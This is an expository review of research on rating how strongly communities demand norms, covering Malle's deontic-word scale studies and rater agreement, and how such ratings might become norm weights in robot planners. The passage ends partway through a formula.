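# Using human ratings of norm strength to set the weights of norms in robots

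## What is being measured and what the robot needs

Robots that clean, carry and fetch things around people have to follow those people's norms, such as keeping quiet while someone else is speaking. Sometimes two norms conflict, and the robot has to break one. To settle these cases, some psychologists and roboticists propose asking members of a community how strongly the community demands each norm. The robot would then give more weight to the norms that are demanded more strongly. The published work so far consists of a few rating studies, several design proposals and some simulated robots.

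### A conflict that labels cannot settle

*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) describes a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that shares a set of rooms with a human. The human wanders at random and sometimes makes a mess, and some messes injure a person who walks in on them. The robot can prevent the injury with a spoken warning if it is in the same room as the human. One of its norms forbids it to injure humans or let them come to harm, and another forbids it to talk to humans while they are speaking.

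Suppose a hospital robot sees a nurse, deep in conversation, about to step onto a wet floor. The robot can either interrupt with a warning or wait politely and let the nurse get hurt. This is a norm conflict, a situation in which every available action violates at least one norm. Most people would want the robot to speak up, but it can't work that out from the norms' labels, because interrupting and letting someone get hurt are both labelled "prohibited".

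Standard deontic logic, the usual formal treatment of obligation, also cannot express how strong a norm is. It has one operator for each kind of norm. $O\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is obligatory, a prohibition of $\varphi$ is an obligation not to do it ($O\neg\varphi$), and a permission is the absence of a prohibition. Malle (2020), in *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, observes that talking on the phone in a train is less strongly prohibited than pushing another passenger to the ground. Standard deontic logic uses the same operator for both prohibitions.

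Conflicts also cause a problem within the logic itself. Kasenberg and Scheutz define a conflict as two obligations, $O\varphi$ and $O\psi$, where $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are not possible together. Standard principles let obligations combine, so the robot ought to do both, which is impossible. Anything follows from an impossibility, and whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory, so everything becomes obligatory, including letting the human walk into the mess. Logicians call this normative explosion, and they can block it only by weakening some principle that otherwise seems self-evident.

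Even with the explosion blocked, the robot still needs a way to decide what to do. In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) start from a weaker logic in which the same act can be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction, so their agent can represent its dilemma. To resolve the dilemma, they attach a weight to each norm and look for the decision with the smallest weighted sum of violations, the "lesser evil".

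### Norms, and the strength of norms

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a given context, on two conditions. Enough members of the community must in fact follow the instruction, and enough of them must demand of each other that they follow it. Sanctions are not part of the definition, since a community might uphold a norm without ever having had to punish anyone. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, keep both conditions, add that the demand holds "to a certain degree", and write the result as a tuple:

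$$N := \langle S, C, A, D^f, P \rangle$$

$S$ is the community, $C$ the context and $A$ the action. $D$ is the deontic operator, which prescribes, permits or prohibits the action, and its superscript $f$ is a force parameter. $P$ is prevalence, the share of the community that follows the norm. The paper's running example is a nurse-assistant robot. One of its norms might be that among the staff and patients of its hospital ($S$), in a patient's room ($C$), being quiet ($A$) is prescribed with moderate force ($D^f$), and most people comply ($P$).

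The context slot matters more than it may seem. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Normativity* entry gives the example of hitting someone, which is fine in a boxing match but not in daily life. Everyday norms are nearly as specific to their settings. Malle, Rosen and colleagues showed 80 people pictures of scenes such as a library, a beach and a restaurant, and asked them to type what one is supposed to do there, or is not allowed to do. Among the ten most common answers for each of eight scenes, 70 of the 80 prescriptions were unique to one scene, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions.

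Some apparent conflicts disappear when the context is specified in enough detail. "Be quiet in a patient's room" seems to contradict "answer the patient's question", but Malle and colleagues treat these as norms for two variants of the same context, one where the patient has asked something and one where nobody has. One could handle the interruption the same way, with a norm against talking over people unless they are in danger. But someone would have to think of every such exception in advance, and numerical weights are meant for the cases nobody thought of.

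Norm strength, the force parameter $f$ in the tuple, is how strongly a community demands that its members follow the norm. The sources also call it normative demand or deontic force. It is easy to confuse with three other things.

Demand is most likely to be confused with prevalence, because people tend to follow strongly demanded norms more often. But Malle and colleagues noted in 2019 that strong demand sometimes persists after compliance has begun to decline, and that a norm of modest strength can be highly prevalent if people gain a lot by conforming. They suggest, as a first approximation, that demand is a linear function of prevalence and other factors, such as the severity of the consequences, but say the exact relationship is unknown.

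If prevalence were a good stand-in for strength, an engineer could point a camera at a crowd and skip the questionnaires. A beach scene in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* shows why that fails. In hot weather the camera would record plenty of beachgoers queueing for ice cream and plenty eating it. Queueing is a norm, while eating the ice cream is just something people like to do. Watching has a second weakness, which is that people who comply with a prohibition usually do nothing visible at all. (Measuring prevalence is not straightforward either. In one of the 2020 experiments its index is the share of participants who press a key to confirm that a norm applies to a scene. That is agreement that the norm exists, which is some way from obedience to it.)

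Preferences differ from norms in that people do not demand that others share them. Many people put milk in their coffee without demanding that others do the same, but they do demand that others queue for coffee. Values, such as fairness or dignity, are broader than norms because they cover many possible actions across many contexts, while a norm requires something specific. A rating study that asked "how important is politeness?" would measure a value, and the answer would not identify which action a planner should weight.

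### Degrees without measurement

*Introducing Grades in Deontic Logics* (Dellunde and Godo, 2008) traces the idea that obligations have degrees to the moral philosopher W. D. Ross, who was dealing with conflicts between duties. The paper's system keeps each norm either true or false, as in standard deontic logic, and expresses the degree separately. The formula $r \rightarrow N\Phi$ means that the norm $\Phi$ has a priority of at least $r$, where $r$ lies between 0 and 1.

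Dellunde and Godo give the example of a company that owes premium customers a discount and forbids discounts on special orders. John is a premium customer who has placed a special order, so in standard deontic logic the two rules produce a contradiction. Dellunde and Godo give the discount rule a degree $r_1$ and the special-order rule a higher degree $r_2$. The contradiction then holds only to degree $r_1$. Any conclusion that holds to a higher degree than the contradiction is kept, so John gets no discount. Only the order of the degrees matters here, not how far apart they are. Degrees of 0.1 and 0.9 lead to the same conclusion as 0.5 and 0.6. Dellunde and Godo also define a separate operator for the probability that agents comply with a norm, which separates something like prevalence from something like strength.

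*Towards a Logic of Graded Normativity and Norm Adherence* (Nickles, 2007) defines degrees of normativity in terms of expectations. Agents revise expectations that only predict what others will do when the evidence contradicts them, but keep expectations that prescribe behaviour. A "soft norm" weakens to some degree when behaviour contradicts it. This ties strength rather closely to compliance, and would have trouble with a norm that everyone still insists on but few still follow. *Modelling Institutions Using Dynamic Deontics* (Frantz, Purvis and colleagues, 2013) replaces the discrete "must", "may" and "must not" of earlier agent models with a continuous scale, so that members of an artificial society can differ in how firmly they hold a norm while it is still emerging.

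In all of this work, the degrees of norm strength come from the designer or the simulated agents, not from measurements of people. Malle tried to measure them in people with four studies of how English speakers rank and rate deontic terms, words like "suggested", "required" and "forbidden". He acknowledges that psychologists who study words like "likely" can compare them with probability, which has its own mathematics, while norm strength has no such grounding. If the continuum exists, speakers share it, and researchers have to infer it from signs such as how people use the words.

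### Two ways to write the number

Malle and his co-authors have proposed two numerical formats for the deontic operator.

| Format | Strongest prohibition | Permission | Strongest prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and colleagues, 2019 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Malle and colleagues, 2020 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

Doubling a 2019 value and subtracting 1 converts it to the 2020 format. But an engineer who reads the 2019 values as strengths will misinterpret them, because "forbidden" is 0 and the number rises as a prohibition gets weaker. Strength in that format is the distance from 0.5. In the 2020 format, the sign gives the direction and the size gives the strength, which is much closer to the input a planner needs.

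The sign can still cause confusion. The 2020 paper suggests a hard threshold for force, such as 0.5, below which the robot must consult a supervisor before trading one norm against another. On a scale from −1 to +1, a literal reading would include every prohibition, even the strongest, because prohibitions have negative values. Presumably the threshold applies to the absolute value.

The formats can also express uncertainty about the value. The 2019 paper describes an earlier proposal that treats prevalence as uncertainty about the demand, expressed as a confidence interval around the estimate. The 2020 tuple has a separate parameter for prevalence and lets the robot estimate both force and prevalence within intervals. The later version seems better because a community can be quite certain about a norm that half its members ignore.

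### A rating and a weight

A planner is the part of a robot's software that compares possible courses of action and picks one. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's design, every norm has a positive weight. At each time step the robot either keeps a norm or suspends it, and each suspension adds that norm's weight to a running total, the violation cost. The planner looks for the course of action with the lowest total. They gave the norm against injury a weight of 40,000 and the norm against interrupting a weight of 5. Ignoring a discount on later steps, interrupting for two steps to give a warning adds 10 to the total, while a single step of injury adds 40,000, so the planner chooses the warning.

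A simple ranking of the two norms would have given the same answer, but weights can give a different one when violations add up. The duty to keep the rooms clean has a weight of 1, so leaving a mess for six steps brings a larger total penalty than interrupting someone for one step, even though the interruption breaks the stronger norm. It is debatable whether a robot *should* reason this way. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) mentions both weights and lexicographic selection as ways to preserve priorities among norms. In lexicographic selection, a lower-ranked norm only breaks ties among actions that satisfy the higher-ranked norms equally well. A designer who chose this method would need human raters to provide only the order of the norms.

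Malle, Rosen and colleagues propose using norm strength, or deontic force, as a single scale for weighing all of the robot's goals across its whole plan. Even efficiency becomes a norm. "Be efficient" is a mild prescription, with a force of perhaps 0.3, which the robot weighs against being polite. Their scheme penalizes the robot for violating norms but doesn't reward it for complying. Otherwise the robot could collect endless reward for all the prohibitions it isn't violating at any given moment, such as those against the countless ways to crash into furniture.

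A strength rating is the number a person gives when a researcher asks how strongly a community demands something. A norm weight is a setting in a machine, and its only meaning is its effect on the machine's choices. Ratings are one of several possible sources of weights. Kasenberg and Scheutz picked theirs by hand, while their companion paper, *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, computes weights from an agent's observed behaviour. *PAVE* (2026), an architecture for simulated societies, uses a prompt to obtain an integer from 1 to 100 for how strongly an agent believes others think one ought to follow a rule. That number resembles a strength rating but does not come from a person.

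The ratings span a much narrower range than the hand-picked weights. In the last of Malle's word studies, the rating scale runs from 1 to 11, so no norm can score more than 11 times as high as another. The hand-picked weights for injury and interruption differ by a factor of 8,000. If weights like those are roughly right, a robot that used the ratings directly as weights would be far too willing to let someone get hurt to avoid being impolite, at least when the impoliteness would otherwise last long enough.

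Turning ratings into weights takes several steps. Researchers have to show that different speakers agree on how strong deontic terms are. Because a robot acts on norms rather than words, they also have to collect ratings of particular norms in particular contexts, and decide whose ratings count when raters disagree. They then have to determine whether a rating of 10 means "twice as strong as 5" or only "stronger than 5", and choose a conversion function (the rule that turns a rating into a weight) that doesn't assume more than the ratings support. Finally, they have to check with people whether they would blame the robot most for violating the norms with the highest weights.

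## Measuring the strength of deontic words

A local who explains a community's norms to a visitor usually indicates how much each one matters. For example, taking your shoes off in a Japanese home is "expected", while bringing a small gift is "suggested". Malle started from this kind of teaching and reasoned that if communities demand some norms more strongly than others, speakers need words to signal the difference. He hypothesized that English speakers agree on how to order deontic terms such as "discouraged", "inappropriate" and "forbidden" by strength.

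A shared ranking of deontic words by strength would help anyone who wants to measure norms. When researchers ask how strongly people are expected to be quiet in a hospital, familiar words are easier to answer with than numbers, provided everyone understands the words the same way.

### Four rounds of ranking and rating

Malle recruited all his participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. For Study 1 he searched dictionaries and thesauruses for words that work as adjectives for an action, and found 20 that prescribe and 19 that prohibit. He then added permission words such as "optional" and "perfectly okay", three to the first list and four to the second, so that each list had 23 words. Because he used only adjectives, he left out "must", "should" and "have to", which parents probably use more than any word on his lists.

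Malle gave each of 120 people one of the two lists, in alphabetical order. The instructions included examples: killing someone out of hatred is very strongly prohibited, feeding your infant is very strongly prescribed, and sitting in the back of a movie theater is neither. Participants dragged the words into a box with the strongest at the top, and put any word they didn't know into a separate box. Only the two ends of the ranking had labels. Malle dropped 11 people with empty records and 15 who were missing six or more responses, which left 94.

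The words on each side fell into four clusters above the permission words, and "tolerated" fell alone between permission and prohibition. But people ranking words have to put one above another even when they see no difference between them. So in Study 2 new participants rated the words from 1 to 10, and could give two words the same number.

Study 2 also tested whether a word's strength depends on its neighbours in the list. Malle split each list into two shorter sets of 10 to 13 words, matched for strength, with four or five words from each list appearing in both sets. He removed the words whose ranks had varied most, such as "compulsory" and "taboo", and words that are rare in speech, such as "imperative". He excluded seven people who gave every word the same rating, which left 197 raters for prescriptions and 196 for prohibitions (he later gives the second figure as 192).

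The average ratings correlated at .98 with the average ranks from Study 1, for both prescriptions and prohibitions. The average ratings of words that appeared in both sets differed by only 0.09 points between the sets, although different people rated them alongside different words.

Ratings had clustered near the top of the scale, so in Study 3 Malle extended it to 11, hoping that people would reserve the extra point for the strongest words. He dropped "insisted on" and "commanded", which speakers mostly use as verbs, and added "encouraged" to fill a gap among the weak prescriptions. He also changed the question, asking participants to imagine joining a new community and judge how strongly it wants its members to do something that is "required", or not to do something that is "forbidden". This question comes closer to measuring norm strength as a community's demand than the one in Study 2,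 which asked how prescribed or prohibited an action is when people use a given word for it.

Half of the 202 people in Study 3 rated 12 prescription words, and the other half rated 13 prohibition words. Everyone then rated each of seven permission words as slightly discouraging (−1), neutral (0) or slightly encouraging (+1). Malle excluded anyone whose ratings spanned no more than one point, which removed one person from the prescription ratings, five from the prohibition ratings and ten from the permission ratings. Prohibitions now separated into five levels, while prescriptions stayed at four.

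Study 4 was meant to produce the final scale. The same people ranked eight words and then rated them, so that Malle could choose words that stayed distinct in both tasks. He added "suggested" and "approved" in the hope of finding a weaker prescription than "encouraged". For the ratings, participants imagined someone telling them that an action was, for example, "barred", and judged how strongly the community tries to deter it, from 1 ("a little bit") to 11 ("extremely"). Of 201 people, he excluded three with almost no variation in their ratings and eight who didn't know at least half the words. (Anyone repeating the study will have to guess one of the words, because "unacceptable" appears twice in his list of the eight prohibitions.)

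### How closely the raters agreed

Malle used two measures of rater agreement. One, the individual-group correlation, compares one person's ratings of all the words with the group's average ratings. A person who orders and spaces the words as the group does gets a correlation of 1, and a person who reverses them gets −1. Malle averaged these correlations over all raters.

The other measure is an intraclass correlation, ICC(2,1), which estimates how well one randomly chosen rater stands in for another. It is the share of all the variation in the numbers that comes from differences between the words:

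$$\text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{words}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{words}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

The rater term grows when some people give consistently higher ratings than others, and the residual term covers all other disagreement. An ICC of .37 therefore means that 37% of the variation in ratings comes from the words themselves. This is about the same amount of agreement as an individual-group correlation of .60. The group average cancels out most individual differences, so when raters use similar overall levels, the individual-group correlation is roughly the square root of the ICC.

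In each cell below, the individual-group correlation comes first and the ICC second.

| Study | Prescriptions, before exclusions | Prescriptions, after | Prohibitions, before exclusions | Prohibitions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ranking) | .60 / .37 | .69 / .48 | .76 / .59 | .88 / .79 |
| 2 (rating, 1–10) | .75 / .54 | .80 / .59 | .75 / .60 | .87 / .78 |
| 3 (rating, 1–11) | .57 / .35 | .73 / .50 | .68 / .48 | .71 / .51 |

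In Study 4, the individual-group correlations ranged from .74 to .83 and the ICCs from .54 to .69, across both tasks and both kinds of norm. For comparison, Malle used data in which people judged how good or bad various behaviours were. The correlation was .68 and the ICC .46 for good behaviours, and .72 and .51 for bad ones. So people agree about the strength of these words roughly as much as they agree about how good or bad behaviours are, and in Study 1 they agreed somewhat more about the prohibition words.

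The "after" columns may overstate agreement, because they leave out people whose ratings correlated negatively with the group's, and removing the people who disagree most is bound to raise agreement. Many of them had probably read the scale in reverse or clicked at random, which would be a good reason to drop them. But the rule would also remove someone who sincerely orders the words differently, and it removed 15 of the 101 people in the prescription half of Study 3. Malle says that in Study 1 the order of the words was much the same with or without the excluded people.

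The choice of words also increased agreement. "Compulsory" means nearly the same as "mandatory", yet participants in Study 1 ranked it far lower on average, and their ranks for it varied a great deal. Perhaps some of them weren't sure what it meant. Malle removed words like this, so the later studies measured agreement about the words that people find easiest to agree on. That makes sense for building a questionnaire, but we learn less about how well people understand each other when the speaker picks the words.

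### The ten-term scale

To pick the final words, Malle calculated a 95% confidence interval for each word's average, which indicates how far that average might have moved with a different sample of people:

$$M \pm 1.96 \times \frac{SD}{\sqrt{n}}$$

$M$ is the mean, $SD$ the standard deviation of the individual ratings and $n$ the number of raters. He kept sets of words whose intervals did not overlap, in the rankings as well as in the ratings. "Encouraged" has an interval that ends at 6.74 and "called for" has one that begins at 6.89, so both could stay. "Essential" and "mandatory" did not make the final scale. These are the mean ratings from Study 4:

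| Prescription | Mean | 95% interval | Prohibition | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| required | 10.30 | 10.09–10.51 | forbidden | 10.58 | 10.40–10.76 |
| expected | 8.87 | 8.56–9.18 | barred | 9.47 | 9.08–9.86 |
| called for | 7.31 | 6.89–7.73 | unacceptable | 7.31 | 6.84–7.78 |
| encouraged | 6.31 | 5.88–6.74 | objectionable | 5.89 | 5.48–6.30 |
| suggested | 5.36 | 4.93–5.79 | frowned upon | 4.25 | 3.94–5.08 |

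One of the figures for "frowned upon" must be wrong. The formula puts the mean at the centre of its interval, but the centre of 3.94 to 5.08 is 4.51, which is not the reported mean. Correcting the mean or either limit would still leave the whole interval below that of "objectionable", so the error doesn't affect the order.

Malle places three permission words from Study 3 between the two sides: "permitted" (0.41), "discretionary" (−0.05) and "tolerated" (−0.25). People rated these on a separate scale from −1 to +1, so the ratings can't be used to measure how far "tolerated" is from "frowned upon". "Called for" and "unacceptable" both scored 7.31, but that doesn't necessarily make them equally strong. One group judged how strongly a community wants something done, another judged how strongly it tries to deter something, and nobody compared the two directly.

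Requiring that intervals not overlap is stricter than an ordinary significance test. If two independent averages have equal standard errors, they must differ by about 2.8 standard errors to be significantly different at the 5% level, but by 3.9 for their 95% confidence intervals not to overlap. The rule applies to averages, so individual raters can still disagree by several points. It also depends on sample size, since four times as many raters would make every interval half as wide and let more words fit on the scale without their intervals overlapping.

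The words' ratings vary more between studies than their order does. Studies 3 and 4 both used a scale from 1 to 11 and an imagined new community. In Study 3, the interval was 7.64 to 8.52 for "barred" and 8.57 to 9.47 for "forbidden". In Study 4, both words scored well above those ranges, and "forbidden" rose by about a point and a half, more than the difference between the two words in either study. An engineer who took the rating for "barred" from Study 4 and the rating for "forbidden" from Study 3 would conclude that "barred" is stronger.

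Several changes between the studies could explain the rise. The list was shorter, the participants had just ranked the same words, and the question about prohibitions now mentioned deterrence. *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime*, a paper on how psychologists measure moral judgment, warns that ratings on labelled scales have meaning only relative to whatever else the rater has in mind, much as a dog can be big for a pet but not for a mammal. Malle's repeated words kept their averages in both sets, but this does not rule out such an effect, because he had matched the sets for strength and the words around each repeated word were therefore about equally strong both times. A harder test would put "unacceptable" in a list of mild words for one group and in a list of severe words for another.

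### Grades of norms, or meanings of words

Malle takes his results as evidence about how people mentally represent norms, not only about vocabulary. His main reason is that some of the words are interchangeable. In Study 2, "called for" and "expected" had indistinguishable averages, and so did "unacceptable" and "disallowed". Different selections of words kept producing four or five levels, so he thinks the levels don't depend on the particular words.

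This argument isn't very convincing. Languages have near-synonyms, so some pairs of words would get equal ratings even if people were only reporting what the words mean. The steady count of four or five levels is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the count depends on the number of raters. Malle had roughly 50 people per list in Study 1 and close to 100 in each later study, and applying the same strict rule to samples of that size will tend to give a similar number of levels.

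Another concern is that people who are given 23 words and told to order them by strength will do so, whether or not they had ever thought of norms as having degrees. Malle anticipates this objection and replies that if the words were mere synonyms, people would order them in different ways. That is a good answer to the suspicion that participants made up the order on the spot. But it doesn't show whether the order reflects the strength of norms or only the meanings of the words. People would surely also agree on how to rank "damp", "wet" and "soaked", but we can check that ranking by measuring the water, and we have no such check for norm strength.

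Ratings allow ties, so they put less pressure on people to separate the words than rankings do. But the instructions in Study 2 told participants that people use these words to express how strongly an action is prescribed or prohibited, which is close to what the study was supposed to find out. In Study 4, people rated the eight words just after ranking them, and may have tried to make their ratings match their rankings. The .98 correlation between Studies 1 and 2 is better evidence that the order of the words doesn't depend on the method, because those studies used separate groups of people.

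Deontic words differ in more than strength. *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) points out that a parent who says "you have to" claims a different kind of authority from an official notice saying that "patrons must". Malle's adjectives also differ in kind, since "illegal" implies a law and "frowned upon" suggests other people's disapproval. A participant who ranks "illegal" above "unacceptable" might be thinking of the police, and a single scale of strength can't separate the thought of police from the community's demand. Malle removed "illicit" because it is mainly a legal word, but kept "illegal" for Study 2.

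In *"Must" people reason logically with "permission" in daily situations?*, Wong, Yang and colleagues (2024) used a less leading task that didn't require people to put words in order. They showed 150 English speakers pictures of eight students, some wearing a red tie, and asked how well a sentence such as "It is obligatory for students to wear a red tie" described the scene. The more ties there were, the more people agreed with "obligatory" and the less with "forbidden". Agreement with "permitted" also rose with the number of ties, but was generally higher than agreement with "obligatory".

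This shows that speakers distinguish the terms without being asked about degrees. But the pictures varied only prevalence, meaning how many students wore the tie. Wong and colleagues were also testing a logical scheme in which each term covers a set of situations and has no strength. One could adapt their method by varying how a community reacts to a violation, from a raised eyebrow to expulsion, and asking which word fits. If people chose "frowned upon" for the raised eyebrow and "forbidden" for the expulsion, that would connect the words to how severely a community reacts.

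Current evidence suggests that English speakers rank deontic words in the same order of strength. This shared order may be enough for a questionnaire, as long as people also follow it when they apply the words to actual norms.

### What happened with "likely" and "possible"

For more than half a century, psychologists have asked people what probability they attach to words such as "likely" and "doubtful". Malle modelled his approach partly on this work. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) summarizes Mosteller and Youtz's synthesis of 20 such studies, which covered 52 expressions. Different groups of people gave broadly similar average probabilities for most of the expressions.

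The exception was "possible", which averaged about 37% even though few people had that number in mind. Some took the word to mean a chance close to zero, and others a chance near 50%. A deontic term could split raters in the same way and still pass Malle's test, because with enough raters the confidence interval around an average is narrow even if almost nobody gave a rating near it. "Condoned" may have split raters this way. Malle removed it after Study 1 because its ranks varied so much, and people seem to disagree about whether condoning something means approving of it or only putting up with it.

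Opposite probability words are not exact complements either. If "likely" and "unlikely" were, their averages would add up to 100. In the human data that Petridis and colleagues use, they add up to 85, and "probable" and "improbable" add up to 84. Earlier research that they review also found that people translate negative expressions into numbers less precisely. So Malle was right to measure prohibitions separately instead of assuming that "objectionable" is as strong as "encouraged" in the opposite direction.

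The most serious difficulty is that a word's strength can depend on context. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models should express doubt, reviews experiments on how people interpret expressions of probability. People read the same expression as a higher probability when the event was common and, with the base rate held constant, when the consequences were severe. A "slight chance" of an injury would then sound more probable than a "slight chance" of a delay.

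If deontic terms work the same way, "unacceptable" will convey a stronger demand when it refers to hitting someone than when it refers to talking loudly. Malle leaves open whether an "unacceptable" harm is always worse than an "objectionable" one, and whether the terms keep their strength when people move from norms about harm to norms about loyalty or sanctity. He can't answer either question from his data because his participants rated words with no action attached.

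Probability words have fixed points. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled average human values for 115 expressions, each based on about 336 ratings, from studies that used different kinds of scale. "Tossup" averaged 0.50 and "impossible" averaged 0, as their meanings imply. Similar fixed points would have been useful when the rating of "forbidden" jumped between Studies 3 and 4.

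### Other languages and language models

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the ten-term scale, a version in another language, or a test of it on language models. The closest evidence from outside English concerns medical guidelines, whose writers choose verbs to show doctors how binding each recommendation is. In *Obligation of guideline recommendations*, Weberschock, Dreher and colleagues asked 136 German-speaking guideline developers to place 13 expressions on a line from 0 to 100, and compared the results with an earlier survey of guideline users.

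The developers gave "must" and "must not" similarly high ratings, but their ratings of recommendations with "shall" and "should" were less uniform. They rated two of the five negative expressions as more binding than their positive counterparts. Their ratings also differed a little from those of the users. The developers rated *soll* ("shall") 8.7 points higher than the users did, and *kann nicht empfohlen werden* ("cannot be recommended") 9.4 points lower. Readers are therefore likely to understand *soll* as less insistent than the guideline's writer intended.

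*Evidence-informed language*, which asked medical students and specialists in German-speaking countries how often they would apply a treatment, found a similar pattern. "Strong" recommendations affected their intentions fairly consistently, while responses to "weak" ones varied widely. Malle's intervals are also wider for the weaker word, extending 0.43 points either side of the mean for "encouraged" and 0.18 for "forbidden". Part of this difference comes from the scale, since ratings near 11 have little room to go higher. But the vagueness of middling words is still inconvenient, because a robot could least rely on a simple rule like "forbidden beats suggested" when both conflicting norms are middling.

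Petridis and colleagues asked 19 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give each of 11 probability expressions a number from 0 to 100. On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people do but gave somewhat higher numbers, and "possible" again caused the most disagreement. Models can evidently match people's ratings in this way and still use the words differently in their own answers. Duan and colleagues looked at the words that models use about their own answers and checked whether the value people give each word predicted whether the answer was right. It did so better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test, but often not as well as other measures of the model's confidence.

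The available tests of deontic words are older or measure something other than strength. Hart and colleagues counted how often models use modal verbs and found that models use "should" and "have to" less often than people do, but use "need to" as often or more often in some kinds of text. These frequencies are weak evidence of how models interpret the strength of the words.

In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) asked several models whether differently worded versions of the same sentence expressed an obligation. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, always answered yes when the sentence contained "must", "should", "ought to" or "have to", and never when it contained a weaker verb such as "suggest" or "encourage". Malle's participants put "suggested" and "encouraged" near the middle of the scale, but a yes-or-no question cannot record intermediate strength. The rewording also changed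 more than the strength, because "I encourage keeping samples sealed" no longer describes a demand on the speaker.

Park and colleagues also used a graded scale, on which 5 meant a clear obligation, and asked 100 people to rate similar sentences with and without "must". GPT-4o's ratings still depended almost entirely on the keyword, rising from 0.10 for everyday sentences without "must" to 4.90 with it. People's ratings rose much less, from 1.90 to 3.33.

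The human ratings bear on the question Malle left open, because people judged the act and the role as well as the word when rating the strength of an obligation. Some sentences described duties that come with a role, such as a waitress taking orders politely, and others described everyday acts, such as playing with a boy's toy cars. With "must" in the sentence, the role duties scored an average of 4.17 and the everyday acts 3.33. Without it, they scored 3.11 and 1.90. The toy-car sentence is odd, since "I must play with the boy's cars" could just express enthusiasm.

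## Rating specific norms in their contexts

On Malle's ten-term scale, "expected" is much stronger than "suggested". A hospital robot can't use that difference until someone has established whether being quiet in a patient's room is expected or only suggested.

Malle and colleagues sketched the missing steps in 2020. The designers first decide which community the robot will join and what role it will have, such as a nurse assistant. They then draw on community members, training materials, hospital manuals and interviews to collect the norms that apply in each context the robot will encounter. Finally, they record how strong each norm is. The result is a starting norm base, a table of contexts and actions with a deontic force in each cell where a norm exists. Community members later correct the table by playing a game with a simulated robot, for example by telling it that announcing itself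 matters more than getting into the room quickly. The experiments Malle and his co-authors have published on this method deal with collecting the norms.

### Which norms people think of

In the norm-generation study described earlier, each participant saw four pictures and had 60 seconds per picture to type answers. Two research assistants then merged answers that meant the same thing, such as "read" and "read a book". Most of the common prescriptions belonged to only one scene, but fewer than half of the common prohibitions did. Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) report in *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* that, on average, 37% of participants mentioned any given top-ten prescription and 27% mentioned any given top-ten prohibition.

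The number of people who mention a norm measures how readily it comes to mind, which may not match how strong it is. Malle and colleagues point out that some beaches allow nudity, so other beaches need an explicit rule against it, whereas no beach allows murder and people don't need to be reminded of that. Someone listing beach prohibitions is therefore more likely to write "no nudity" than "no murder". A norm base built only from such lists would probably lack some of the strongest prohibitions, including the one against injuring people.

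In the norm-detection study, 100 participants had to recognize norms instead of recalling them. They saw a scene and 14 actions, one after another, and pressed a key to indicate whether each action was prescribed there (or, for another group, prohibited). Seven of the actions came from the lists for that scene and seven from the lists for other scenes. People nearly always recognized the scene's own prescriptions and rejected those from other scenes about half the time. In a larger version with 360 recruits, people accepted the scene's own prescriptions 95% of the time and those from other scenes 51% of the time. For prohibitions, the figures were 83% and 68%.

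So people agree much more about norms when someone else names them. But neither the generation study nor the detection study measured norm strength. An acceptance rate of 95% only means that nearly everyone thinks the norm applies, and a trivial norm can score as high as a grave one. Most people would probably agree that you should push your chair in when you leave a library table, but hardly any would care much if you didn't. Speed isn't an established measure of strength either. People took 1.09 seconds to accept a scene's own prescriptions and 1.33 seconds to accept borrowed ones, but Malle and colleagues noted in 2020 that the relation between speed and deontic force still needed study.

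An empty cell in the starting norm base means that the action is irrelevant in that context. But people accepted about half of the prescriptions borrowed from other scenes' lists, and Malle and colleagues suggest that such norms may still apply, only more weakly. If so, designers should ask people to rate every collected norm in every context, so that a weak norm gets a low number instead of a blank.

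### Rating the same act in different situations

Social psychologists had people rate acts in specific situations long before anyone wanted such ratings for robots. In *Behavioral appropriateness and situational constraint as dimensions of social behavior*, Price and Bouffard (1974) had 52 undergraduates rate from 0 to 9 how appropriate each of 15 behaviours is in each of 15 situations. The behaviours came from diaries that students had kept for a day, and included talking, eating, belching and fighting. The situations included a church, an elevator and a football game.

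The behaviour, the situation and the combination of the two each accounted for a substantial share of the variation in the ratings. The combination is the most awkward for a robot's designers, because without it they could give each act a fixed strength and shift all the strengths up or down for stricter or more relaxed places. Under that scheme, laughing would have to be more appropriate than crying by the same margin at a funeral as at a party. *The Taxonomic Classification of Behaviors and Situations* (Price, 1974) used ratings like these to group behaviours into four clusters and situations into another four, and found that some behaviour clusters were uniquely appropriate in certain situation clusters.

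Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova (2023), in *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States*, had 555 American adults rate the appropriateness of 37 behaviours in the same 15 situations. Averaged over all situations, drinking water scored highest, at 7.70, and fighting lowest, at 0.71. In four random splits of the situations into groups of seven and eight, the behaviours' average ratings in the two groups correlated at 0.83 to 0.92. The researchers take this as support for treating overall appropriateness as a property of the behaviour itself.

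That may sound like an argument for giving each norm one strength everywhere. But averaging over seven or eight situations hides most of the differences between them. The Spearman–Brown formula, which relates the reliability of an average to the reliability of its parts, also works backwards, and gives a rough estimate of the correlation between two single situations:

$$\rho = \frac{r}{n-(n-1)r}$$

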